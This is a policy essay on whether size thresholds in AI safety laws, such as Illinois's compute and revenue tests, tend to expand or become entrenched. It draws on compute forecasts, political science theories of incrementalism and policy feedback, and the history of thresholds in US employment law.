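# Whether AI rules limited to large developers later expand or become entrenched

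## How size thresholds work and how their coverage changes

Many laws bind only firms above a certain size, known as a size threshold. Employment statutes often base the threshold on the number of employees, and banking rules base it on assets. Since 2025, several American states have passed artificial intelligence laws with thresholds based on the computing power a developer uses and its revenue. Some thresholds later fall, so that the rule reaches smaller firms. Others stay the same for decades or rise, and the firms they exempt come to defend them. It is still unclear which of these will happen to the thresholds in the AI laws, and why.

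Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, is a typical rule with size thresholds. It applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning a model that took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single sums or multiplications by a computer) to train. That total is the model's training compute. According to the law firm Crowell's guide to the act, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), every such developer must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model and must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2028, a developer that also earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo a yearly independent audit. A firm with the same model but $400 million in revenue is exempt from the plan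 and the audit, and a firm whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations is exempt from all of these requirements, whatever its revenue.

A rule's coverage is the set of firms, models or places it binds, and its stringency is how much it requires of them. California's 2025 law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the Illinois act but does not require an outside audit, so the Illinois law is more stringent with the same coverage. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 without changing the duties would widen coverage but not stringency. The distinction matters when reading a law's history, because a legislature can strengthen a law repeatedly without extending it to more firms.

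### Why lawmakers count size

One reason for size thresholds is that much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose an audit costs $2 million for a developer of any size. That is 0.4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue and 20% for one with $10 million.

Supervision is also easier when there are few firms to watch. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted fewer than ten developers in the world with models trained with more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations at the end of 2024. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than a million models at the time, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. A small state office can get to know ten firms, but not the owners of a million models.

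The third reason is a belief that risk follows size. For AI, this belief rests on scaling laws, the observation that models perform better as developers use more compute to train them. Compute therefore serves as a rough proxy for capability, and capability as a rough proxy for the power to do harm. Direct tests of capability or risk would come closer to what lawmakers care about, but they are harder to define and measure, whereas a developer can count its operations without arguing over what they mean. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments for the experts advising California's governor, compare the threshold to a speed limit, which governments set even though 65 miles an hour is no more natural a number than 66.

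If the danger comes from a few very large models, a law that covers only the six firms developing them covers the right firms. Extending it to six hundred firms would use the regulator's staff on harmless cases and impose compliance costs on small firms without improving safety. Wider coverage is therefore not an improvement in itself, and a threshold that never changes may have been set at the right level.

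### Four routes

Coverage can change in four ways:

1. A legislature passes a new law, or amends the old one, with a different number in it.
2. An agency changes the number, using authority that the law delegated to it.
3. The rule contains a phase-in, a timetable that extends it to smaller firms on set dates.
4. Nobody touches the text, but firms grow or technology changes, and different firms end up on each side of the line. Political scientists call this drift.

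The second route can take several forms. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may amend the 10^25 threshold that marks models as posing "systemic risk", though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the act contains no formula for when or by how much. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI went further, making its 10^26 threshold apply only until the Secretary of Commerce wrote a definition, which was due within 90 days. Pistillo and Villalobos found that, more than a year later, the department still had not produced one. President Trump then revoked the order.

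The Illinois date of 2028 delays some duties for large developers but never extends them to small ones, so it isn't this kind of phase-in.

The routes also differ in who has to act. To lower a threshold by statute or agency decision, supporters of wider coverage must get the change approved, so their opponents succeed if nothing happens. With a phase-in, or with drift as firms grow past the threshold, coverage widens by default, and the firms about to be covered need a vote to stop it.

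### The arithmetic of a fixed line

The speed of drift depends on the growth rate. If a quantity stands at *s* today and multiplies by *g* every year, it reaches a line *L* after ln(*L*/*s*) / ln(*g*) years. A developer whose largest model used 10^25 operations, and who quadruples its training compute each year, reaches 10^26 after ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.7 years. Starting from 10^24, it needs 3.3 years. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, takes 4.6-fold yearly growth as the trend for the largest training runs. At that rate, going from 10^25 to 10^26 takes about 1.5 years.

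Dollar thresholds drift far more slowly than compute thresholds. If a rule covers banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and bank assets grow 5% a year including inflation, the threshold halves relative to bank assets in about 14 years (ln 2 / ln 1.05). It then covers the banks that a $5 billion threshold would have covered at the start, without legislators having voted to lower it. Falling by a factor of ten in relative terms would take about 47 years, compared with under two for the compute threshold.

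A fixed compute threshold can cover many more models within a few years. In Epoch AI's data, only two models had used more than 10^23 operations in 2020, but developers released over 40 of that size in 2023 alone. A law written in 2020 to cover the two models that used the most compute would have covered dozens of fairly ordinary ones three years later.

Two careful forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many models will exceed the training-compute thresholds now in force. Epoch AI first projects the largest training run of each future year from spending on hardware, the price-performance of chips and the length of runs. It then estimates the sizes of that year's other models from the pattern of 2010 to 2024, when a few were near the largest and many were far below it, and counts how many exceed a given threshold. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027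 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment stalls, gives 10 and 61. An aggressive scenario, which assumes among other things a trillion-dollar computing cluster, gives 80 and 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) also models the distribution of releases by training compute and counts those above each threshold. Its 90% ranges for the end of 2028 are 45 to 148 models above 10^26 and 103 to 306 above 10^25.

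The two forecasts roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both use Epoch AI's dataset of notable models. Both also extrapolate a trend in compute that developers could depart from. Epoch AI counts a base model and the versions built on it as one model, while a regulator might count several.

Kumar and Manning found that the number of covered models stays much steadier when the threshold is defined relative to the frontier. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 models released in 2030 come within a factor of ten of that year's largest training run. Lawmakers who want to keep supervising the leading few developers could use a relative threshold. A developer's duties would then depend on what its rivals had trained, so it could no longer check its status against a fixed number.

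Counts of actual models are less complete than the forecasts because most developers keep their training compute secret. Pistillo and Villalobos reported around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and none known above 10^26. By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 above the lower threshold and two above the higher one: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch AI labelled speculative. Another 22 models were too close to the lower threshold to classify. In July 2026, Crowell still put the number above 10^26 at "only a handful".

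### Models, firms and the double test

The forecasts are for the number of models, but most of the duties fall on firms. Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI and Google made 14 of those. If the same dozen companies release most of the models that cross 10^26 by 2030, the number of covered models could grow a hundredfold while the number of covered firms barely changes.

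A rule that requires both high compute and high revenue usually covers fewer firms than either test would alone, and never more. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of around $100 million for a training run at 10^26 operations, which a well-funded start-up can spend before it has sold much. In Illinois, such a start-up has only the lighter duties, even if its model is as dangerous as any other. The revenue test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rise sharply in January can go most of a year before the heavier duties apply.

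Today the compute threshold excludes more developers than the revenue threshold, since many firms earn $500 million in revenue and very few train models with 10^26 operations. If training runs keep growing at close to their past rate, 10^26 will become common within a few years, and the revenue threshold will exclude more developers. Coverage by the strictest duties will then depend on how many AI developers reach $500 million in revenue, which will happen much more slowly and has little to do with what their models can do.

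### Drift below the line

Contrary to the assumption so far, a dangerous model will probably need less compute next year than it does today. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute required for a given capability threefold each year. A capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 10^25 two years later, and developers could then train a model with that capability while staying well under the threshold. Each year the law would cover more models but miss more of the capability it was written to address.

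Some techniques speed this up, and a developer could use them on purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss four: fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model; reusing old models to train new ones; expanding an existing model instead of starting afresh; and heavier computation when the model is used, known as inference. They estimate that expansion saves 20% to 76% of training compute, and they suggest that regulators assume up to a tenfold saving from reuse. The best-known form of reuse is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student that falls below. Whether that works depends on whether anyone checks unreleased models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no regime with an independent technical means of verifying reported compute.

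The tenfold figure deserves some caution because it draws on cases where the student was about a tenth of the teacher's size, which does not mean the student was as good as its teacher. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. They say the underlying studies were not designed to measure such savings.

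Developers can also shift compute from training to inference, which neither the European nor the former federal threshold counts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times more compute on each answer usually reduces the training compute needed about a hundredfold. At that rate, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would need 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24. Because every answer needs the extra compute, this approach suits someone who needs a few very good answers but not a chatbot with millions of users. Arnold and Bernardo reply that training compute is still informative because, for any fixed amount of inference, the model with more training tends to do better.

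Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards the threshold only when it uses more than 15% of the original model's training compute. In the published scaling data, a 2% fall in a model's error is about the smallest improvement that stands out from noise. Reaching it takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they round to 15%. Ordinary fine-tuning uses under 1%, so the rule would exempt hobbyists but cover a developer who stops training just under the threshold, at 9 × 10^25 operations, and then uses another 2 × 10^25 on what it calls fine-tuning.

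A real case of this drift came to light in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that pushed the frontier of capability. As IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports, McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to algorithms. McCandlish also said that a 10^26 line had already left one incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, and that Anthropic, which had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed California's law, had been recommending 10^25 since June. In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the line. If they are, Anthropic is still a covered developer in Illinois, but the release-report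 requirement does not apply to its smaller models. A rival with efficient methods and no giant model would not be covered at all. The disclosure also casts doubt on the counts above, because Epoch AI inferred many of its compute figures from benchmark scores, a method that will tend to overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient developer.

### The case for building in updates

Arnold and Bernardo concluded from all this, well before the disclosure, that updating is "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They expect any fixed threshold to fail by default, possibly in both directions at once, by covering models that have turned out harmless and missing dangerous ones that were cheap to train. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) agreed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the final report of the group they were advising, that thresholds need a mechanism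 for change. They added that the metric may need replacing as well as the number.

Legislators have reasons to hesitate before letting agencies update thresholds. Firms dislike rules whose scope may change, lawmakers fear that an agency will stretch a law on extreme risks to cover everyday chatbots, and state agencies may lack the expertise to choose a new number. Arnold and Bernardo propose reviews on a predictable schedule, a designated body with enough staff to make the updates, and a purpose clause that limits future changes, for instance to the most advanced models in at least one domain. They also think that many disputes over the number are really about one class of firm, and that an explicit exemption or a lighter tier of duties would settle them with less damage. They would keep any exemption for open-source models open to revision too.

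The last condition is the hardest to meet. An exemption that an agency can withdraw is less secure, so the firms that hold it have a strong reason to ask the legislature for a firmer one.

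## What incrementalism and policy feedback theory predict

Two political science theories are relevant to whether a narrow rule later widens. Incrementalism, an account of how officials make decisions, treats a first law as a step that later laws can correct. Policy feedback theory describes how a law changes the resources, interests and beliefs of the people who will fight over the next one. Most of this research is about pensions, farm supports and budgets, so applying it to an AI compute threshold requires some inference.

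### Lindblom's case for small steps

In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), the economist Charles Lindblom compared two ways an official could make policy on inflation. The textbook way, which he called the root method, is to rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and list every possible policy, including abolishing all prices and markets. The official then uses economic theory to predict each policy's results and chooses the one with the highest total value. Lindblom thought no one could do this. He said officials actually use the branch method, or successive limited comparisons. Under this method, the official aims to keep prices level, considers one or two other goals, and chooses among a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. When the results come in, the official repeats the process.

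Lindblom accepted that officials who work this way neglect important outcomes, alternatives and values, but he expected others to look after them. As Pal (2011) recounts in *Assessing incrementalism*, he assumed that every important interest has a watchdog, and that bargaining among the watchdogs takes more into account than any single planner could. He took the idea partly from markets, where prices settle at levels that no one planned.

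If officials cannot agree on goals, they cannot judge a policy by whether it serves those goals, so Lindblom proposed judging it by whether they agree on the policy itself. His example was the steady support in Congress for extending old-age insurance. On one explanation, liberals supported it because they wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, and conservatives because they hoped public pensions would reduce union demands for private ones.

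Legislators who disagree about AI can still agree on a law. One may want the largest developers covered because their models look dangerous, and another may accept the law because it leaves the start-ups in the district alone. A threshold of 10^26 operations satisfies both, and neither has to persuade the other about how dangerous AI is. But a proposal to lower the threshold would take away the second legislator's reason for voting yes.

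Lindblom's "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979) argued that the speed of change depends on how often the steps come as well as on how big they are. He was replying to critics who called incrementalism a recipe for timid government. A legislature that lowers a threshold by 20% every year has cut it by about two-thirds after five years (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), a larger cut than halving it once. Small steps also provoke less opposition. Karl Weick's *Small Wins* (1984) made a similar point about social problems, arguing that a series of finished results of moderate size attracts allies and deters opponents.

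Lindblom later qualified his claim about watchdogs. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business holds a privileged position in democracies. Governments depend on firms for jobs and investment, so officials attend to firms' needs even without lobbying. By 1979 he conceded that this skews the bargaining on which his theory relied. With AI thresholds, covered and exempt developers both have people to speak for them, but the people a future accident would hurt mostly do not, because nobody yet knows who they are.

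### Where small steps teach too little

Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, objected in 1967 that small decisions make sense only in the context of larger ones. After the United States adopted the Truman Doctrine and set out to contain the Soviet Union, it made many small decisions about Greece, Turkey and Iran that are hard to understand without knowing about that larger decision. Etzioni proposed "mixed scanning", in which officials occasionally survey the whole field roughly and examine a few parts of it closely. In AI law, choosing between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations is a small decision that follows from the larger decision to use training compute as the measure.

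Incrementalism also depends on policymakers learning from each small step. Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner pointed out in 1979 that a small trial is uninformative when its effects take years to appear, or appear only once the intervention passes some critical size. In *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism* (1980), Ian Lustick set out four conditions that make the method less useful, and used them to explain why some organisations with very complex problems turn to central planning.

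Rare disasters make it especially hard to learn from experience whether a law works. Suppose a law either does nothing about a 2% annual chance of an AI catastrophe or halves it. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then about 90% (0.98^5) in the first case and 95% (0.99^5) in the second. After five such years, a legislature has learned almost nothing about whether its law works, let alone whether to extend it. It has learned something about compliance costs at large firms, which appear in the first year, but little about costs at small ones.

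Lindblom also assumed that officials can undo a small step that goes wrong. Half a century later, Pal found this to be one of the theory's weakest assumptions, because research on path dependence (the way early choices narrow later ones) had shown how hard some small steps are to reverse. Atkinson (2011), in *Lindblom's lament*, raises another possibility, that no further step follows. That seems to be common. Frank Baumgartner, in *Some Thoughts on Reform Miracles*, writes that specialists handle most issues most of the time, making marginal adjustments and under-reacting to changes around them. He calls this "hyper-incrementalism", and it lasts until the pressure for a rethink becomes strong enough to end it.

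Jonathan Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, found that Lindblom's critique of comprehensive planning has held up well, but that hardly anyone still defends incrementalism as a complete strategy. Parts of it, such as searching near the current solution and adjusting repeatedly, are thriving in computer science and operations research. Bendor's findings give good reason to doubt that a legislature will set the right size threshold the first time, but they don't ensure that anyone will correct it later.

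### How a policy changes its own politics

Political scientists trace policy feedback to E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in his 1935 book on the American tariff that "new policies create a new politics". In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Paul Pierson (1993) sorted the research that followed into two mechanisms. A policy gives some people resources and incentives to act politically. It also has what Pierson called interpretive effects, giving everyone information and cues about what the issue is and whose side they are on.

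Pierson's examples of the first kind include policies that grew and policies that provoked a backlash. After Congress made Civil War pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand more, as Theda Skocpol showed in her history of early American social policy. In the early 1970s, Congress passed regulatory laws that applied across many industries, and executives who had seldom thought of themselves as a class discovered common interests. They founded the Business Roundtable and revived the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Federation of Independent Business, a lobby for small firms.

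The 1970s backlash helps explain why size thresholds appeal to lawmakers at the start. A law that binds five companies gives the others no reason to organise against it. Lowering the threshold later gives many firms a reason at once, and by then some of them may belong to a trade association with a Washington office.

Interpretive effects could work against extension too. Once a statute defines a "frontier model" by a numerical threshold, investors and journalists may treat anything below it as ordinary. Founders may come to see their companies as small businesses that the law is supposed to protect. Nobody has measured either effect for AI laws, and both could fade quickly if a model below the threshold did something alarming.

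Feedback among ordinary voters probably matters less here than it does for pensions, because pensioners know they receive a pension, while people whom a safety plan saved from an accident never find out. Pierson suspected that effects on the mass public might turn out to be the most important kind of feedback, and Campbell (2012), reviewing research on American and European social policy, found that existing policies do change people's capacities, interests and beliefs. But feedback is not guaranteed even when people can see the benefits. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a study of opinion on the Affordable Care Act, Lawrence Jacobs and Suzanne Mettler argue that other influences can offset it.

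That leaves smaller groups with a tangible stake, including the developers and the auditors whom Illinois will require. The auditors would earn more if Illinois lowered its revenue threshold, which makes them the closest parallel in current AI laws to the Civil War veterans.

### Lock-in and capacity

Pierson borrowed his account of lock-in from the economics of technology, where Brian Arthur had listed the conditions under which an early choice becomes entrenched: high set-up costs, gains from experience, benefits from doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations. A compute threshold meets some of these conditions. California and Illinois use the same numbers, so developers avoid a second set of tests, and a state that chose a lower number would give up that convenience. Covered firms hire compliance staff, while exempt firms can plan their training runs around the threshold.

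In a 2000 article on increasing returns, Pierson used an urn to show why early events matter so much. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the expected final share of red balls rises from 1/2 to 2/3. By the hundredth draw, the urn holds 101 balls and a single draw shifts the expected share by less than one percentage point. Pierson argued in 1993 that feedback matters most where interest groups are not yet well established, which describes AI better now than it will in ten years. The urn model leaves out scandals, which can undo decades of accumulated advantage.

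Financial lock-in is very strong. Ronald Reagan could not privatise Social Security because current contributions pay for current pensions, so a generation of workers would have had to finance both their parents' retirement and their own. British governments had never let a comparable earnings-related scheme mature, so Margaret Thatcher was able to shift much more of the system to private provision. An AI threshold creates no financial lock-in this strong, because lowering it would not make anyone pay twice. Any entrenchment will therefore have to come from organised opposition or neglect.

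Skocpol's other kind of feedback works through state capacity. Officials who carry out one policy build the staff and skills for the next. In the Depression, Sweden already ran public works programmes and could turn them into a policy for managing the whole economy. Britain had built its administration around unemployment insurance and found it much easier to pay more benefits than to create jobs. Pierson considered this the least well established of the feedback effects, partly because scholars were vague about which capacities mattered. He expected it mainly where government has to be intrusive and officials need specialised skills.

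Frontier AI regulation looks like such an area. But the skills an agency acquires may not be the ones it needs to extend the rules to smaller developers. An office that has spent three years reading six companies' safety plans will be good at that, but it will have had no practice at finding and supervising six hundred small developers, which is closer to tax administration.

Three later lines of work deal with policies that erode. In one, the political scientist Jacob Hacker studied how Americans lost protection against social risks such as illness while the statutes mostly stayed the same. Opponents who lacked the votes to repeal a programme could still block updates to it, so its protection weakened as conditions changed, a process called drift. Exempt AI developers could likewise block updates to a threshold, since one hostile committee can stop an amendment in most American legislatures.

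Eric Patashnik asked why some reforms unravel after their sponsors have moved on. Congress removed many tax breaks in 1986, then spent years adding breaks back. Airline deregulation lasted because it broke up the old arrangement and new carriers built their businesses on the result. By this reasoning, an extension of AI rules to smaller developers is most vulnerable in the months just after the vote and safest once firms have reorganised around it.

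Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver (2015) described self-undermining feedback, the reverse of lock-in. A policy can impose unforeseen losses on groups with the power to complain, and their complaints build until the policy changes. A threshold imposes such losses on covered firms when exempt firms can charge the same customers less.

Policy feedback theory can explain both expansion and entrenchment, which makes it a little too flexible. Pierson complained in 1993 that persuasive examples were easy to find, but general statements about how often and when each effect occurs were rare. The problem remains for anyone applying the theory to a two-year-old law.

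### Sequencing in climate policy

Climate researchers have tried to use policy feedback deliberately. Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner argued in 2017 that governments can first support clean technology, for example with solar subsidies, and then introduce or raise carbon prices. The support makes the technology cheaper and builds an industry that profits from stricter rules. Michael Pahle and colleagues generalised the idea in 2018, using Germany and California as their cases. They examined barriers to stricter policy, such as high costs, losses for particular groups and weak institutions, and asked which early measures would lower each one in time for the next step.

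Both papers are mostly about how strict rules are, but the same reasoning applies to whom they cover. California's carbon market began in 2013 with power plants and large industry and added transport fuels two years later, as the original rules had scheduled. By then the state had working registries and auctions, and fuel suppliers joined a system whose early problems others had already fixed.

The comparison with climate policy has a large gap, because a solar subsidy creates companies that lobby, while a reporting duty on the biggest AI developers creates no comparable group of winners apart from auditors and perhaps some firms that sell safety tests. A government that wanted to follow the climate sequence would first have to give small developers something they need, such as free evaluation tools or a public testing service, so that the duties cost them little when they arrive. A narrow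 first law does none of this by itself, so anyone who expects it to expand as carbon pricing has needs to explain what would lower the barrier.

### Callander's race

In *Regulating AI*, the Stanford political economist Steven Callander (2025) argues that policymakers have little time to correct AI rules. When they already know the right rules for an industry, they can impose them before it becomes powerful. They do not yet know the right rules for AI, and they learn about its harms mostly by watching people use it. That requires the industry to grow, and by the time policymakers know which rules are needed, it may be powerful enough to block them.

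Callander treats political power as the ability to deliver votes, directly or through donations. An industry's power, he argues, depends on how many people work in or around it, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it has, and whether its supporters live in places that decide elections. He cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle, as a warning.

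If policymakers' learning and the industry's power both depend only on the industry's size, as a strict reading of the argument assumes, then slowing the industry's growth does not help policymakers. They succeed if harms become clear enough to regulate well before the industry is large enough to block regulation, and slower growth delays both moments without changing which comes first. Slowing the industry helps only if policymakers also learn from things other than its growth, such as laboratory tests, or benefit from having more time for studies and hearings.

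Regulators do learn from other sources, to some extent. Callander grants that they should wait for laboratory results if laboratory tests could reveal the harms, but he thinks such tests reveal little about a technology's effects on society. That is persuasive for effects on jobs or schools, but less so for the dangers that frontier laws address, such as help with building weapons, since developers can test for those before release. Getting companies to share the results is harder. Callander's earlier work with Hongyi Li found that firms with private knowledge of harms are reluctant to share it, and more so in a competitive market. McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's models was voluntary.

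An industry's size and its political power are less closely linked than the race suggests, as one of Callander's own examples shows. He asks how different finance would look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the malpractice of the 2000s rather than after. But Congress created the bureau in 2010, against one of the richest lobbies in Washington, because a crisis had turned voters against the banks. A powerful industry can lose when the public is angry enough, though it may well win again once the anger passes. This is a reason to think that regulation tends to get harder as an industry grows, but that there is no fixed point after which it is too late.

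Callander also writes as if the AI industry were a single interest group, though he hopes that it will split. A size threshold splits it from the start. The lower compute threshold that Anthropic recommends would cover more of its competitors and more of its own models. This split may produce two lobbies, with large developers resisting heavier duties and small ones resisting wider coverage. Legislators could then find it easier to make the rules stricter than to extend their coverage.

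His first remedy is to give authority over AI to an independent agency, ideally a new one, because Congress would usually need a supermajority in the Senate to overrule it. This protects the agency's decisions about thresholds if it has the power to change them. But when a threshold is written into the statute, the supermajority rule makes it harder for anyone to change, including people who want to lower it. His other remedy is to keep the sources of political power in separate companies, for instance by dividing the firms with the most money from those with the most jobs and the most public sympathy.

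Callander's point about technology also applies to which developers a law covers. He expects the first successful firms to lobby for standards that suit their own methods, and later entrants to copy those methods because doing so is safer. Duties written around six developers and their very large training runs may poorly suit a company with a different approach. That company could then reasonably oppose being covered, and a legislature would have to rewrite the duties before it could sensibly extend them.

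### Six predictions

These arguments yield predictions that older thresholds can support or contradict:

1. Exempt firms organise to keep their exemption, and the more numerous they are and the more costly the duty, the longer the threshold stays where it is. The 50-employee threshold in US family leave law, unchanged since 1993, is the sort of case to check. Extensions that pass without a fight from small-business groups would count against the prediction.

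2. Covered firms want their rivals covered, but only where they compete for the same customers. They may settle for an exemption of their own, as owners of one-room pubs did in Germany in 2008 when a court let them opt out of smoking bans that larger premises could already avoid with a separate smoking room.

3. Coverage widens more readily once an agency has some years of practice with the rule. Congress lowered the threshold in federal job discrimination law from 25 employees to 15 in 1972, within seven years of the enforcement agency opening its doors. If skill matters, extensions should follow periods of steady enforcement and be rare where no agency had the job.

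4. A visible failure just below the threshold opens a window for extension, as when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 with assets under the line that Congress had raised five years earlier. Officials under pressure to look decisive have less reason to prefer small steps, as Pal argues, so changes made in such a window should be larger than usual. They should also be easier to reverse if they come before firms have invested in complying.

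5. A phase-in that keeps its early dates usually finishes, and one that slips tends to end in a permanent exemption. Each delay gives the firms still waiting more time to organise and more reason to hope. American regulators repeatedly postponed an outside audit of financial controls at small listed companies, until Congress excused those companies for good in 2010.

6. Extensions come early or not at all. Both Callander's race and Pierson's urn imply this, while Lindblom's theory allows a step at any age. US tobacco is an awkward case for the race, since Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes only in 2009, when their makers had been a powerful lobby for generations.

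## Employee-count thresholds in employment law

Congress has put headcount thresholds into employment statutes since 1935, and their later histories differ widely. In each law below, the threshold is written into the statute, so only Congress can change it. States may cover smaller employers, and many do.

| Law | First threshold | Later thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance (1935) | 8 employees | 4 from 1956, 1 from 1972 |
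| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, on job discrimination (1964) | 100 from 1965 | 25 by 1968, 15 from 1973 |
| Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | 25 from 1992 | 15 from 1994 |
| Family and Medical Leave Act (1993) | 50 | none |

### Unemployment insurance

State legislators tried for years to insure workers against unemployment and nearly always failed. Witte counted 65 bills in 24 states in 1933 alone in *An Historical Account of Unemployment Insurance in the Social Security Act*, but Wisconsin was the only state to pass a law without federal help. Legislators elsewhere feared that a tax on their own employers would handicap them against competitors in other states. The Social Security Act of 1935, whose preparatory staff Witte had directed, dealt with this by taxing payrolls in every state, at 3% from 1938. Employers could offset up to 90% of the tax with contributions to a state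 fund. Employers in a state without a fund had to pay the full tax, and within two years every state had a fund.

The unemployment tax applied to employers with eight or more workers in at least 20 weeks of the year. The number eight seems to have been a compromise. A 1934 bill had used ten, the House committee that rewrote the 1935 bill narrowed the coverage the bill's drafters had proposed, and the Senate committee wanted four. The threshold existed for administrative reasons. The Social Security Administration's *Unemployment Insurance*, a 1948 advisory council report, describes it as a temporary provision to simplify the programme's early years.

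Many states never used the federal exemption for firms with fewer than eight employees. As Price (1985) shows in *Unemployment Insurance, Then and Now, 1935-85*, some 20 jurisdictions already covered smaller firms in 1938, and ten of them covered firms with a single employee. By 1948, 17 had a threshold of one employee, 12 had thresholds between three and six, and only 22 still used the federal threshold of eight.

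The 1948 council thought the temporary reason for the exemption no longer applied. The ten early jurisdictions, including places as different as Pennsylvania and Wyoming, had covered the smallest firms since 1937 without serious trouble. The separate old-age insurance programme was also collecting contributions and wage records from small employers across the country. The council even suspected that a threshold made administration harder, because states with one had to audit firms near the line and question them about their headcounts. The exemption left 3.4 million workers uncovered in an average week.

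Congress took longer to agree, cutting the threshold to four workers in a 1954 act that took effect in 1956, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Unemployment Insurance Employment Coverage Timeline*. A 1970 act, in force from 1972, reduced it to one worker or a quarterly payroll of $1,500. Price puts coverage at less than two-thirds of wage and salary workers in 1938 and 96% in January 1985, though part of that increase came from extending coverage to whole occupations.

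### How much payroll records explain

Better payroll administration removed the stated reason for exempting small employers. Evidence of this was available by 1948, and arguably earlier, but Congress kept exempting firms with four to seven workers until 1956 and the smallest firms until 1972.

The exemptions that the council itself accepted support the administrative explanation. It judged farm and household workers too hard to cover for the time being, and Congress did not cover them until 1978, six years after it had covered the smallest shops. Even then, a farm owed the tax only if it had ten workers in 20 weeks or paid $20,000 in wages in a quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists no change to either number up to 2020. By then inflation had cut the $20,000 to about a quarter of its 1978 value, so the wage test covers much smaller farms than it did at first, while the ten-worker test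 still applies at the same size.

The cost to newly covered firms also mattered. States could lower an employer's tax rate once it had a record of few layoffs, and by 1948 the average rate was 1% or less in 15 states. A newly covered small firm had no such record, and federal law kept its rate at 3% for the first three years. The council proposed that states charge new entrants no more than the state's average rate. Without such a change, small firms brought in by a lower threshold would have paid perhaps three times the rate of established competitors, and their owners would have had a fair complaint.

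Twenty-nine states had also provided in advance that their own thresholds would fall whenever the federal one did, so one act of Congress could change the law in most of the country without further state legislation. State AI laws could also adopt whatever threshold a federal statute sets, although they would then follow increases as well as cuts.

Congress also narrowed coverage in 1948, the year of the council's report, when it responded to a Supreme Court decision by restricting the definition of an employee. Some 500,000 people lost coverage, including outside salesmen. Occupational exemptions were expanding while the size exemption faced opposition.

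This history is evidence against the prediction that extensions come early or not at all, since the last one came 37 years after the first law. The process resembles the small steps Lindblom described, with states running the trials. However, the skill that made extension possible came mostly from a related programme that had covered small employers from the start. AI regulators have no such programme to draw on, since no tax office already collects figures on training compute from small developers for another purpose.

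### Job discrimination law

Title VII forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In July 1965 it applied to firms with 100 or more employees, and the threshold then fell in yearly steps to 75, 50 and 25. The steps gave employers time to prepare and limited the first caseload of a new agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The smallest firms were permanently exempted for a different reason. In the 1964 debate, Senator Norris Cotton of New Hampshire argued that a small businessman who hires an employee comes close to choosing a partner. This is an objection to government involvement in a personal relationship, so better record-keeping would not answer it.

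Congress lowered the threshold to 15 employees in the Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1972. The EEOC's *Milestones* counts this as the fourth attempt since 1964 to make Title VII more effective. A Senate committee had proposed eight, so 15 was another compromise. The same act extended the law to state and local governments, schools and universities. It also let the EEOC sue employers, a power the agency's *The 1970s* stresses. EBSCO's *U.S. Congress Mandates Equal Employment Opportunity* gives the votes as 303 to 110 in the House and 62 to 10 in the Senate. Employers with 15 to 24 workers got another year to prepare, under a clause that remains in Congress' *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act 1964* (1964).

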